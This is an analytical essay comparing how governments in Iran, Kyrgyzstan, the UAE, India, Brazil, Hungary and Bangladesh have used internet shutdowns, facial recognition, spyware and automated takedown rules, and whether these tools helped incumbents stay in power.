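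The collapse of Iran's currency set off protests on 28 December 2025 that spread to at least 46 cities, according to UN News' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026). On the evening of 8 January, the authorities cut internet and mobile connections. The UN investigators cited credible reports that security forces had orders to carry out a "decisive" crackdown without restraint.

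Nobody knows how many people died. According to UN Geneva (2026), the Iranian authorities reported more than 3,000 deaths, including members of the security forces, and some civil society groups estimated up to tens of thousands. The 30,000 that Vesteinsson mentions is among the high estimates. Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN fact-finding mission, spoke of "thousands" of deaths and more than 24,000 reported arrests, according to Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown* (2026). The estimates differ by a factor of ten largely because the shutdown kept witnesses from sending out pictures and investigators from checking names.

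The Islamic Republic survived, and the shutdown probably helped by making it harder for protesters to coordinate. But the worst violence began at about the same time as the shutdown, so their effects can't be observed separately. Shooting thousands of people and arresting tens of thousands more could well have ended the protests even with the internet running, though the government would have found the violence much harder to hide.

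The January shutdown lasted 20 days. The authorities imposed another after American and Israeli strikes in late February, and it lasted 88 days, according to Amjadi (2026) in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*. Iranians spent well over half of the first five months of 2026 largely cut off from the global internet. The justification was much stronger the second time, since a country under bombardment has reason to fear cyberattacks and leaks of military positions, but it does not explain the censorship that remained after the shutdown. In *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, Habibinia (2026) found in June that connections were slower than before and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN.

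### Who stays connected

Some Iranians never lose access to the wider internet. Officials, approved journalists and other favoured people can get "white" SIM cards, which bypass the filters. The public learned more about these cards in November 2025, when the social network X began to display the country each account connected from. The display showed that several officials were using X from Iran without a VPN, though the authorities have long blocked the site for everyone else.

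Tiered access of this kind makes a shutdown easier to sustain. It spares the people best placed to object from losing service, and an open connection in a disconnected country is a valuable private reward of the kind that selectorate theory describes. Russia's whitelist, by contrast, selects websites rather than users, so a loyal governor in a Russian city loses the same services as a dissident. That may help explain why so many loyalists complained.

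Even so, white SIM cards do not protect the rest of the economy. *The Internet Blackout Did More Than Disconnect Iran* (Miller, 2026), published on an opposition website, describes damage to jobs, investment and innovation. The site is partisan, but the claim is plausible because small businesses in Iran sell through Instagram. The losses are also politically dangerous, since economic distress set off the protests.

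### Drones, cameras and informers

Iranian officials have used facial recognition most visibly to enforce dress rules. In March 2025, UN investigators reported that the authorities had installed it at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran to find women without headscarves (The Journal, *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns*). The authorities had also flown surveillance drones over public places and had probably used cameras on major roads in the search.

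Iran still relies on people for much of its surveillance, and an app called Nazer extends that work to volunteers. Police and vetted members of the public can use it to report an unveiled woman in a car, a taxi or even an ambulance, along with the time and place, according to Iran International. The dress rules matter politically because the death in custody of Mahsa Amini, whom police had arrested over her headscarf, led to mass protests in 2022. But a woman without a headscarf does not necessarily oppose the government, so the app is weaker evidence of political targeting than Moscow's preventive detentions.

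### A smaller copy in Kyrgyzstan

In July 2025, Kyrgyzstan's President Sadyr Japarov gave the company ElCat a state monopoly on international internet traffic, initially for a year. This is a simpler tool than a Russian-style whitelist or a national network like Iran's, neither of which Kyrgyzstan has built. A small, landlocked country has few cables across its borders, so controlling them is much cheaper than filtering every provider's network. But a monopoly can raise prices, and a single fault can disconnect everyone.

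The monopoly would be especially useful to a Kyrgyz president, because uprisings removed Japarov's predecessors in 2005, 2010 and 2020. There is no good evidence yet that officials have used it against protesters, so Kyrgyzstan in 2025 was roughly where Russia had been in 2020, with a new power and little record of its use. Kyrgyzstan's facial recognition is hardly sovereign, since OVD-Info reports that the country joined Russia's system in 2023. Russians on Moscow's wanted list, including people who fled the draft, can therefore be traced there.

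### How much depended on AI

| Measure | What it mainly relied on | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns in Russia and Iran | Legal orders and control of networks | None needed |
| Russia's whitelist | Filtering equipment and a list | Little |
| Preventive detentions in Moscow | Face matching, with police at stations | Essential at this scale |
| Draft enforcement in the metro | Face matching and draft records | Large |
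| Iranian dress rules | Cameras, drones, police and informers | Moderate |
| The killings in Iran | Armed men | None shown |
| Kyrgyzstan's traffic monopoly | Ownership of the international links | None |

AI helped officials significantly when they needed to find particular people, but very little when they wanted to silence everyone. The Iranian crackdown, the most decisive act of repression in any of the three countries, depended on men who were willing to shoot. If many of them had refused, neither the shutdown nor the cameras could have worked.

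Control of the network reduced the number of people who could refuse an order to shut down the internet. When dozens of companies run their own links abroad, a shutdown needs the cooperation of all of them, and any one could delay, leak the order or go to court. Russian providers must now comply when the FSB demands a shutdown, and they are not liable to their customers for it. In Kyrgyzstan, the government needs the cooperation of only one state company. Theorists of AI-enabled coups expect obedient machines to reduce rulers' dependence on people who might refuse orders. For internet shutdowns, governments have already achieved much of this through legislation and ownership of a few cables.

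## The United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil: three counterweight states compared

Russia and Iran have tried to make their networks work without the rest of the world. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), India and Brazil want foreign investment and foreign chips, and commentators often present them as alternatives to dependence on Washington or Beijing. Their political systems have little in common. In Freedom House's *Freedom in the World*, the UAE scores 18 out of 100 and India 62. If sovereign AI entrenches incumbents by itself, all three should show signs of it. If it does so only where nobody can stop a government from misusing it, the effect should differ among them.

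### The ruling family's AI company

Emirati officials have called their largest AI project essential for data sovereignty, according to Just Security. President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended its unveiling in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for a 10-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, the largest such campus outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 would build it and run it with American partners.

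Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed controls G42, the UAE's main AI company, and chairs the government's AI council. He is also the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Members of the US Congress and the Biden administration scrutinised G42 over apparent ties to Emirati and Chinese companies that specialise in surveillance and spyware.

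The UAE is an odd counterweight, because it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for advanced American chips. Chatham House counts it among the middle powers that have "picked a side". It also points out that OpenAI promotes its national partnerships as built on "democratic AI rails", although the first official partner was the UAE, a federation of monarchies.

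The two governments reserved the campus's computing power for American cloud companies and other approved providers, and promised to check who the customers are. These checks should help keep the technology away from unapproved buyers, but they would do little to stop an approved Emirati agency from using it to look for critics.

Most of the campus has not been built yet. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the planned capacity, were complete. The war with Iran has also changed the plan. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named the new campus as a possible target. Sources told Reuters that officials now expected to spread most of the project across the country and were considering putting the most sensitive data, such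 as the military's, inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, one of the American partners, has said that the first gigawatt will be enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Ellison has a commercial interest in the project, but if he is right, a company that the president's brother controls would help run the systems that officials throughout the government rely on. *How National AI Clouds Undermine Democracy* (Chhimpa, 2025) describes a smaller version that already exists, a government cloud in Abu Dhabi that Microsoft runs with Core42, part of G42. Chhimpa wants independent boards with legal power to audit such clouds and reject harmful uses. In the UAE, it is hard to see who would enforce a board's decision against the ruling family.

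### Dissidents in prison before the AI arrived

The Emirati authorities were monitoring critics well before they announced the campus. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that links texted to Ahmed Mansoor, a blogger and human rights defender, would have installed Pegasus on his phone. An earlier edition of Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* records fines for three former American intelligence employees who had provided the government with hacking software. The software's targets included people the government saw as opponents.

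In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld 15-year sentences for Mansoor and four other human rights defenders, according to the 2025 edition of Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*. Authorities said their online writing had supported a terrorist organisation. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) calls the convictions of 53 defenders and dissidents in the same mass trial unfair. Mansoor had been in custody since 2017 and another of the five, the academic Nasser bin Ghaith, since 2015. G42 was founded in 2018, so its AI can't have led to either man's detention.

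Emirati rulers also have little room to become more entrenched. The UAE bans political parties and holds limited elections only for an advisory body, and seven hereditary rulers have the final say over laws, the executive and the courts. Most residents are foreigners, whom the authorities can deport. In July 2024 a court gave 57 Bangladeshis long prison sentences after they protested in support of the uprising against Sheikh Hasina. The president pardoned them that September, and the authorities began to deport them. Surveillance may help the police find protesters, but even without it, protests pose little threat to a government that can expel most of its population.

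The remaining threat to an Emirati ruler comes from his relatives. Sheikh Zayed, the current president's father, replaced his own brother as ruler of Abu Dhabi in 1966, and in 1987 a brother of the ruler of Sharjah tried to depose him. Software that searched the messages of officials and princes could help a ruler detect such a plot, or help a relative who controlled the software carry one out. Outsiders have no evidence that anyone has used it for either purpose, but they probably wouldn't see any even if someone had, because a ruling family has no reason to make its disputes public.

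### India's three-hour rule

India's national AI programme has mostly civilian aims. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing for Indian companies and researchers and supports models in Indian languages. Chatham House describes the programme's goals as better healthcare, farming and welfare for a population with many languages. A model that answers farmers' questions in Marathi, for example, does not help the police find protesters. Critics of the government worry much more about its power to remove social media posts than about the AI programme.

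For years, the Indian government's power to block online content rested on Section 69A of the country's information technology law. The Supreme Court upheld the section in 2015 because it allowed blocking only on a few grounds, such as sovereignty and public order, and required written reasons and a hearing for the people affected. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) describes how Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government then built a second route without those limits. Since 2023, federal and state agencies, including the police, have been able to send notices about content that they consider unlawful under any Indian statute, without having to invoke sovereignty. The notices go through an online portal called Sahyog, which a cybercrime centre under the Home Ministry set up, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting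 social media posts taken down, explained* (2026).

In February 2026 the government gave platforms three hours to obey a notice, down from 36. It also required large platforms to automatically find and block any content "exactly identical" to something they had already removed after a notice. A platform that fails to do so risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted 41,357 items in India under local law in the second half of 2025 (about 225 a day) and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026 (about 30,000 a day). Meta attributes the rise to automatic detection of identical copies, not to the number of formal orders. The government's own figures fit this explanation. Agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July, and at that rate Meta's services alone restricted at least 15 items for every address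 that officials flagged on any platform.

A program can find exact copies without AI by giving each image a digital fingerprint and comparing it with a list. But the rule gives people less chance to refuse, an effect that theorists of AI-enabled coups would recognise. A platform's staff used to have a day and a half to read a notice and question or refuse it. They now have three hours for the first post and no part in decisions about its copies. If a police officer flags a lawful post by mistake, the software repeats the mistake wherever the post appears.

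The Indian National Congress, the main opposition party, believes that this has happened to its leader, Rahul Gandhi. On 25 November an official of its youth wing asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the automatic blocking rule. Meta had blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes in India between late September and late November, and the petition argues that they had only Gandhi's name or photograph in common. An officer may have flagged a single post, after which the software blocked every post with the same picture. That would be careless rather than partisan, but the opposition would still lose its posts.

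Like the party's opponents, a cartoonist and a journalist have complaints. Instagram restricted the account of Satish Acharya, a political cartoonist, for about a month. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reports that Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist, received notices from two police forces in Uttar Pradesh, a state that Modi's party governs. Inspectors signed the notices, and Gupta claims that their superiors knew nothing about it.

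Modi's party, the BJP, dismissed protests at Meta's offices as vandalism. Meta opposed the petition in court and calls its system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining. There is a reasonable case for the rule. A fake video of a candidate can reach millions of people in 36 hours, and Vesteinsson considers the accompanying requirement to label AI-generated content a positive step. But three hours is too short for a platform to check a doubtful notice, so the safest choice is to remove the post. State authorities also sent 82 percent of the flagged addresses, and Modi's opponents govern some of those states. The published total doesn't show how many notices protected Modi, how many protected his rivals and how many concerned ordinary crime.

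### Cameras, spyware and voters in India

Control of facial recognition in India is similarly divided, because the Delhi police answer to the central government and most other forces answer to state governments. After riots in Delhi in 2020, the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people from records such as driving licences. Shah defended the software as neutral, saying it matched faces without regard to religion. Critics replied that officers still choose which footage to search and whom to arrest, and accused the police of concentrating on Muslims. The state of Telangana became one of the heaviest users of the technology under a regional party that opposed the BJP, and an activist there took the police to court after officers photographed him in the street.

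The evidence about Pegasus is stronger on who was targeted than on who was responsible. In July 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that Gandhi's number was on a leaked list of phones that clients of NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, may have wanted to monitor, though being on the list does not prove that a phone was attacked. A committee appointed by India's Supreme Court examined 29 phones and found malware on five, but could not establish that it was Pegasus, and the court said the government had not cooperated. In December 2023 Amnesty International reported traces of Pegasus on the phones of two Indian journalists. The government has never confirmed buying Pegasus, and the technology minister told parliament in 2021 that India's checks and balances made illegal surveillance impossible. NSO says it sells only to governments, so an Indian agency is the most likely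 culprit, but the evidence does not show which one.

Indian courts have sometimes checked takedowns, but not reliably. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected a challenge to the Sahyog portal from the social network X. In October 2026, however, a high court held that natural justice requires notifying users whose posts are removed, which the rules don't demand, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) reports that the Delhi High Court has asked for responses to the site's own challenge over two blocked videos about Supreme Court hearings. The comedian Kunal Kamra is also challenging the portal in Bombay, where the government had still not filed its reply in July 2026, according to Benwal's *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond* (2026).

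Voters have been a more effective check. In the 2024 general election, three years after the Pegasus reports, the BJP fell from 303 seats to 240 and lost its majority, so Modi now needs coalition partners. If surveillance has made him harder to remove, the effect was too small to save that majority. Congress had also defeated the incumbents in Karnataka and Telangana in 2023. In 2026 young Indians built a nationwide protest movement, partly with digital tools, under the satirical name Cockroach Janta Party.

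This doesn't settle the question for the future, because the BJP lost its majority before the three-hour rule existed and the next general election is not due until 2029. The Wire, summarising Freedom House's 2026 survey, reports that India remains a multiparty democracy but that harassment of journalists, critics and political opponents has grown significantly. Some of the risk has nothing to do with AI. A 2023 law gave the prime minister and a cabinet minister two of the three seats on the panel that chooses election commissioners. The panel had previously included the chief justice under an interim arrangement.

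### Brazil's money and its missing law

In July 2024 Brazil's government announced a $4 billion plan for sovereign AI, meant to give Brazilians and their institutions more control over how AI develops there. About $1 billion was for state-owned technology firms. Such firms already run tax and social security databases, so the plan could give powerful AI to an organisation that holds records on nearly everyone. Public ownership does not by itself make this dangerous, because although a state firm answers to ministers, parliament and public auditors can question it more easily than they can question a foreign cloud supplier such as Amazon.

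Civil society groups have asked for Brazil's planned AI law to protect fundamental rights, but the law has not yet been passed. The Senate approved a bill, but in June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote and said that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later Congress postponed it until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). A lower house committee has approved a narrower bill that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão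 aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

The delay matters most for policing, because Brazil's 2018 data protection law does not cover public security. The Senate's bill would restrict live facial recognition in public places but leave exceptions for the police, while many campaigners want a complete ban. Meanwhile the cameras are spreading. States and cities own most of them, and the largest network belongs to the city of São Paulo, whose mayor was endorsed by former president Jair Bolsonaro. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Bolsonaro's rival, therefore has no direct control over it. Police can still misuse the cameras against protesters or poor neighbourhoods, but local control makes them ill-suited to keeping a national leader in office.

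Brazil has already had a case of surveillance for political ends. Federal police concluded that the intelligence agency used Israeli software during Bolsonaro's presidency to track the phones of politicians, judges and journalists. Bolsonaro denied wrongdoing. He lost the 2022 election, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup to stay in power. He needed generals to obey him, and tracking phones did not secure their obedience. The former heads of the army and the air force testified that they had refused to take part in the plot.

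Lula, the incumbent, had a close race in 2026 too. In the first round he won about 45 percent of the vote and Bolsonaro's son Flávio won about 47 percent. Lula then won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79 percent to 48.21, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flávio Bolsonaro refused to accept the result and asked for it to be annulled. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) describes chaos at some polling places after officials extended voting by two hours at the last minute. That complaint is about how officials ran the vote and doesn't involve AI.

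Lula trailed in the first round and won by less than four points, so voters could plainly have removed him. Brazil is therefore some evidence that a government can pursue sovereign AI without entrenching itself, although the plan is young and most of its effects are still to come. In his victory speech, Lula said that Brazil had defeated foreign interference through digital platforms, and called for stronger digital regulation because the country was nobody's backyard. He may be right about the interference and still benefit from the new rules. But he will need the votes of a conservative Congress, which has good reason to look for clauses that favour him.

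### Who gives the order

| | UAE | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official aim | Data sovereignty and an economy less reliant on oil | Public services and Indian languages | National control over how AI develops |
| Main builders | G42 and American companies | Private companies with public subsidies | State firms and private suppliers |
| Control of security uses | The ruling families | Central and state governments | Mostly states and cities |
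| Main checks | Almost none inside the country | Elections, courts and opposition-run states | Elections, courts, Congress and governors |
| Is the incumbent harder to remove? | Removal was already very unlikely | No clear sign by 2024, and the 2026 rule is untested | No sign in the 2026 election |

The same spyware has had very different consequences in the UAE and India. Mansoor is in prison, and no Emirati court has investigated who attacked his phone. Gandhi leads the opposition in parliament, and his party is suing the government. Indian journalists, judges and voters account for much of that difference. Comparing three countries that differ in so many other ways can't prove this, but the explanation is consistent with Carter and Carter's finding that Huawei's projects led to more digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies.

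Brazil and India offer a closer comparison, because Brazil once adopted a stricter deadline than India's. In October 2022, ten days before the presidential runoff, Brazil's electoral court gave platforms two hours to remove posts it had ruled false, and allowed its president to extend a ruling to identical posts elsewhere. Bolsonaro's supporters called this censorship, and a court with that power can abuse it. But Bolsonaro was the incumbent, and the judges did not work for him. The technical task is almost the same in India. The difference is that the order there can come from the incumbent's own subordinates, such as a police inspector whose superiors answer to a party fighting the next election.

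Technology explains the change within India better. The country had the same prime minister, courts and constitution in early 2026 as in late 2025, yet Meta's restrictions rose 130-fold. The new rule made automatic blocking compulsory, but it could not have produced 30,000 restrictions a day if people had to make each decision. Automation also lets a government act much faster than a court can respond. The next hearing of the Congress case is on 18 January 2027, almost 16 weeks after Meta blocked the first post in the petition, whereas Brazil's two rounds of voting were three weeks apart. The Delhi judges may well strike down the rule long before the general election of 2029, but a party that loses its posts in the last weeks of a state campaign would not win its case until voting had ended.

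## Hungary and Bangladesh: incumbents who fell despite these tools

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years, and Sheikh Hasina governed Bangladesh for more than 15. Both had phone-hacking or interception equipment, sweeping laws and agencies that watched their critics. Hasina fled during an uprising in August 2024, and Orbán lost an election in April 2026. These tools were not enough to keep either of them in power, but it is harder to say whether the tools had been helping them until then.

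### Hungary's sovereignty office

Hungary's parliament created the Sovereignty Protection Office by law in 2023, and it opened on 1 February 2024, according to Népszava's *Döntött a parlament, megszűnik a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal* (2026). Its official task was to investigate foreign interference, and it dealt with foreign money and influence rather than chips, data or AI models. Hungary is therefore a better test of whether surveillance protects an incumbent than of what technological sovereignty leads to.

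The office, which had 6.2 billion forints (about €15 million) to spend in 2025, worked mainly by publishing reports that portrayed the government's critics as threats to the country. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* lists Transparency International Hungary, the investigative outlet Átlátszó and opposition parties among its targets. When Átlátszó sued for damage to its reputation, the office argued that a court could not examine whether its reports were true because they were opinions, but the office lost in the first instance.

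Hungary's intelligence services had more intrusive tools. In 2021 journalists revealed that someone had used Pegasus spyware against Hungarian reporters, opposition politicians and businesspeople critical of the government. Direkt36's *Inside the covert operation to bring down the party* recounts that the Hungarian state later turned out to have bought it. The services need only the justice minister's permission to watch someone, and the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly found fault with this. After the 2022 election, control of the services moved from the interior ministry to the Prime Minister's Office under Antal Rogán, one of Orbán's closest confidants.

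### Facial recognition for minor offences

On 18 March 2025, members of Orbán's majority submitted a bill to ban Pride marches, and parliament passed it within a day, according to IFEX's *HCLU calls on European Commission to take action over new legislation* (2025). The official reason was child protection, not sovereignty. The ban covered gatherings that displayed content a 2021 law kept from minors, including anything that "promotes" homosexuality. Attendees risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

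The same package let police use facial recognition for every minor offence. Previously, they could use it only for offences that carried a jail sentence. Now they could use it to identify a jaywalker or someone at a banned march, as Liberties' *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* points out.

The EU's AI Act forbids police to use real-time facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as finding the victims of serious crimes. Hungarian police compare still images, for instance from street cameras, with a government database. Liberties and three other rights groups argue that this still counts as real time. Officers connect directly to the database, so they could get a name while a march was still going on, and the Act counts identification after a short delay as real time if it can still affect how people behave at the event. If police matched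 the images days later, only the looser rules for "high-risk" systems would apply, and those were not due to take effect until 2026.

The dispute therefore depends on how fast the police can get a match. The groups inferred the speed from the system's design and had not seen officers use it at a march. Their argument is reasonable, but no court has ruled on it. Seventeen governments asked the European Commission to use its full powers against Hungary, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. In October 2025, EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* was still criticizing the Commission's silence.

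### The march

Police banned the Budapest Pride march of June 2025, even after the mayor declared it a municipal event to get around the law. It became the largest Pride in the city's history. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* puts the turnout at 200,000 to 300,000, while the organisers estimated 350,000 to 400,000. ECNL also reports that people spotted facial recognition vans there and at a smaller march in Pécs that October. But according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Hungary*, the authorities announced that they would not fine the Budapest marchers. There is no public evidence that police identified any of them by face. The authorities did open a criminal investigation of the mayor. Robson's *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (2026) reports that proceedings against organisers were later dropped.

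A threat of fines deters people best when they expect few others to turn up. Suppose the police are willing to fine 1,000 marchers 200,000 forints each. In a crowd of 10,000, each person has a one in ten chance of a fine, an average cost of 20,000 forints, or about €50. In a crowd of 250,000, the average cost is 800 forints, or about €2. Facial recognition makes it easier to identify marchers, but the government still has to issue the fines and deal with the anger they cause. Moscow's police avoided this problem by using their cameras to stop a few known activists on the way to a protest.

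### The man with the camera belt

Shortly before the 2026 election, Direkt36 published documents about an operation against Tisza, the opposition party leading the polls. In February 2025, someone using the name Henry began messaging a 19-year-old who had volunteered for the party as an IT specialist. Henry first threatened him, then offered him money to return. The plan was to put a recruit in control of Tisza's computer systems, with hidden access in case the party threw him out, and to paralyse the systems before the vote. Henry knew whom the young man had met at a restaurant, and predicted a leak of activists' names a day before it happened.

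The young man played along and passed the messages to the colleague who protected the party's systems. They built a belt with a hidden camera, apparently to expose Henry. On 8 July, after an anonymous tip that the two planned to film child pornography, police searched the young man's home and his colleague's office on a boat. They found no child pornography. Before the tip reached the department responsible, the Office for the Protection of the Constitution, a domestic intelligence agency, had telephoned police leaders to insist on a search. According to a source close to the case, the agency then discouraged the police from looking for Henry and pressed them to investigate the belt as illegal military equipment.

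Detectives on the case believed that only a secret service could have run such an operation, but they had no direct proof, and the agency denied any link to Henry. The evidence that the agency interfered with a police investigation is stronger than the evidence that Henry worked for it. Personal data of Tisza supporters, including 200,000 users of the party's app, also leaked in October and November 2025, but nothing in the documents shows that Henry's team was responsible.

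Nothing Henry described required AI. The plan depended on recruits, and the one Henry tried hardest to win over reported everything to the party. The police were not fully reliable either. Detectives kept writing up what they found about Henry after their superiors told them to focus on the belt, and some of those reports reached journalists.

### The defeat

On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, and Orbán conceded. His alliance won 52 seats and the far-right Mi Hazánk six, on a record turnout of 79.6 percent, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). Early reports gave Tisza 138 seats.

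Tisza received about 53 percent of the party-list vote and 71 percent of the seats. Orbán's party, Fidesz, had rewritten the electoral system in 2011 in a way that strongly favours whichever party comes first. This was formal entrenchment, as Levinson and Sachs describe it, and it worked for Fidesz in the 2014, 2018 and 2022 elections. When Fidesz came second, the same rules gave Tisza enough seats to change the constitution.

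### Bangladesh: surveillance without a usable election

Hasina's government intercepted calls and messages through its National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre and bought equipment abroad. In 2021 the broadcaster Al Jazeera reported that Bangladesh's military had acquired from an Israeli company a device for intercepting mobile phones, although Bangladesh does not recognise Israel, and that Israeli experts had trained Bangladeshi officers near Budapest. The army said the device came from Hungary and was for UN peacekeeping. The UN said Bangladeshi troops in its missions had no such equipment. In 2023 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the monitoring centre had bought a vehicle that can intercept nearby phones.

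Bangladesh's Digital Security Act of 2018 allowed police to arrest people without a warrant for what they wrote online. By early 2023 it had led to more than 7,000 cases, according to the law minister. The government relied almost entirely on ordinary interception and prosecution, and there is little sign that it used AI.

The main opposition party, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), boycotted the January 2024 election because it did not expect a fair vote, and Hasina won easily. Bangladeshis who wanted to remove her therefore had no practical way to do so at the polls.

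In June 2024 a Bangladeshi court restored a rule that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. Students protested, and police and ruling-party supporters attacked them. On 18 July the government cut off the internet in almost the whole country. Broadband began to return after five days and mobile internet after ten. A minister blamed a fire at a data centre, but an official inquiry later found that the minister and the monitoring centre had ordered the shutdown.

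For about a week, the shutdown, a curfew and some 10,000 arrests seemed to work. Detectives held six of the movement's leaders and had them read a statement on video calling off the protests. Other students rejected it and kept protesting. Surveillance is best at finding organisers, but that was not enough here because others could take their place. By 3 August the crowds were demanding that Hasina resign.

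About 100 people died the next day, and the government cut mobile internet again. That night the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, told his commanders that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew, according to officers who later spoke to journalists. Hasina had appointed him six weeks earlier, and he is related to her by marriage. On 5 August huge crowds entered the capital and she flew to India. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died since the start of July, most of them shot by the security forces.

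Iran's rulers also combined a shutdown with mass shootings, and they survived. The timing suggests that Hasina fell because Bangladesh's army refused to join the shooting. The police had been shooting for weeks, and she fell within a day of the army's refusal. The comparison with Iran can't prove this, because the two countries differ in many ways. One commander refused on behalf of the whole force, much as in the version of the officers example in which refusals cluster.

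### Why they lost power

The most important reason Orbán lost power in Hungary is that officials counted the votes correctly. He had tilted the campaign in his favour for years, through state media and public money, but he accepted the result. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) attributes the size of the vote against him mainly to economic stagnation, inflation and falling living standards. Orbán campaigned on what he called the danger to Hungary's sovereignty from Brussels and Ukraine, but voters cared more about prices. One election can't isolate the effect of that message, but it counts against the idea that appeals to sovereignty reliably win support.

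Economic anger mattered in Bangladesh too. The original dispute there was over secure government jobs, and although software can help police find angry people, it can't provide the jobs they want.

EU membership probably weakened Orbán, mostly through money. The EU had frozen billions of euros because his government had violated the rule of law, and Tisza promised to get them released, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). Membership may also have made falsifying the count riskier. The AI Act had no visible effect on the police. The EU's highest court found that part of the 2021 child protection law broke EU law, but not until April 2026.

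Both incumbents also lost people from their own side. Péter Magyar, Tisza's leader and now prime minister, came from Fidesz circles, and his former wife had been Orbán's justice minister. He broke with the party in February 2024, the month the sovereignty office opened. He had been an insider so recently that he was hard to portray as a foreign agent. His defection gave the opposition a candidate, whereas the Bangladeshi army's refusal directly brought down the incumbent.

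Alternatively, the tools may have been too weak, or officials may have hardly used them. This fits Hungary fairly well. The police had facial recognition but fined none of the Budapest marchers, and Tisza believed it had successfully defended its systems. It fits Bangladesh less well, because Hasina's government used its most drastic measures, including a national shutdown. Neither government relied heavily on AI, so we can learn little from these defeats about one that does.

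### What two defeats can refute

Orbán and Hasina lost power despite spyware, restrictive laws and control of the internet, so these tools do not guarantee survival, though they may still have helped. Fidesz lost the list vote by almost 15 points. If surveillance and intimidation had moved three in every hundred voters from Tisza to Fidesz, narrowing the gap by six points, Orbán would still have lost heavily. In Brazil, where Lula won by less than four points, the same shift would have been enough to change the winner.

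Their long periods in office don't settle the question either. If surveillance halves a ruler's yearly risk from 10 to 5 percent, as in the earlier example, the chance of lasting 15 years and then falling in the sixteenth, as both did, is 2.1 percent without surveillance and 2.3 percent with it. Such a record is almost equally likely either way. (The real calculation would be messier, because both governments acquired their tools gradually.)

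### What the successors inherited

Databases, contracts and legal powers usually remain when an incumbent falls. Hungary's new parliament chose to give up some of them when it voted on 30 June 2026 to abolish the sovereignty office, by 135 to 44 with six abstentions. The bill makes the Justice Ministry the office's legal successor, so the ministry presumably receives its files, but forbids it to continue the office's work. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) noted that the law still needed the president's signature.

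Two days later the health minister switched off software that recognised hospital staff by their faces as they arrived and left, according to Népszava's *Itt a vége, kikapcsolták az arcfelismerő rendszereket a magyarországi kórházakban* (2026). Because this took only a minister's order, another minister could presumably reverse it.

The police power to use facial recognition for minor offences has lasted longer. In June six rights groups asked the government to restore the earlier limits, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). The ban on Pride was also still law that month, but the police allowed the march. Czene's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026) reports that Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, suspects that the 2025 ban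 came on Orbán's instructions and that the police acted differently in 2026 because the government had changed. Magyar said that the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the same rules, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026). He offered to amend the law if civil groups thought it necessary.

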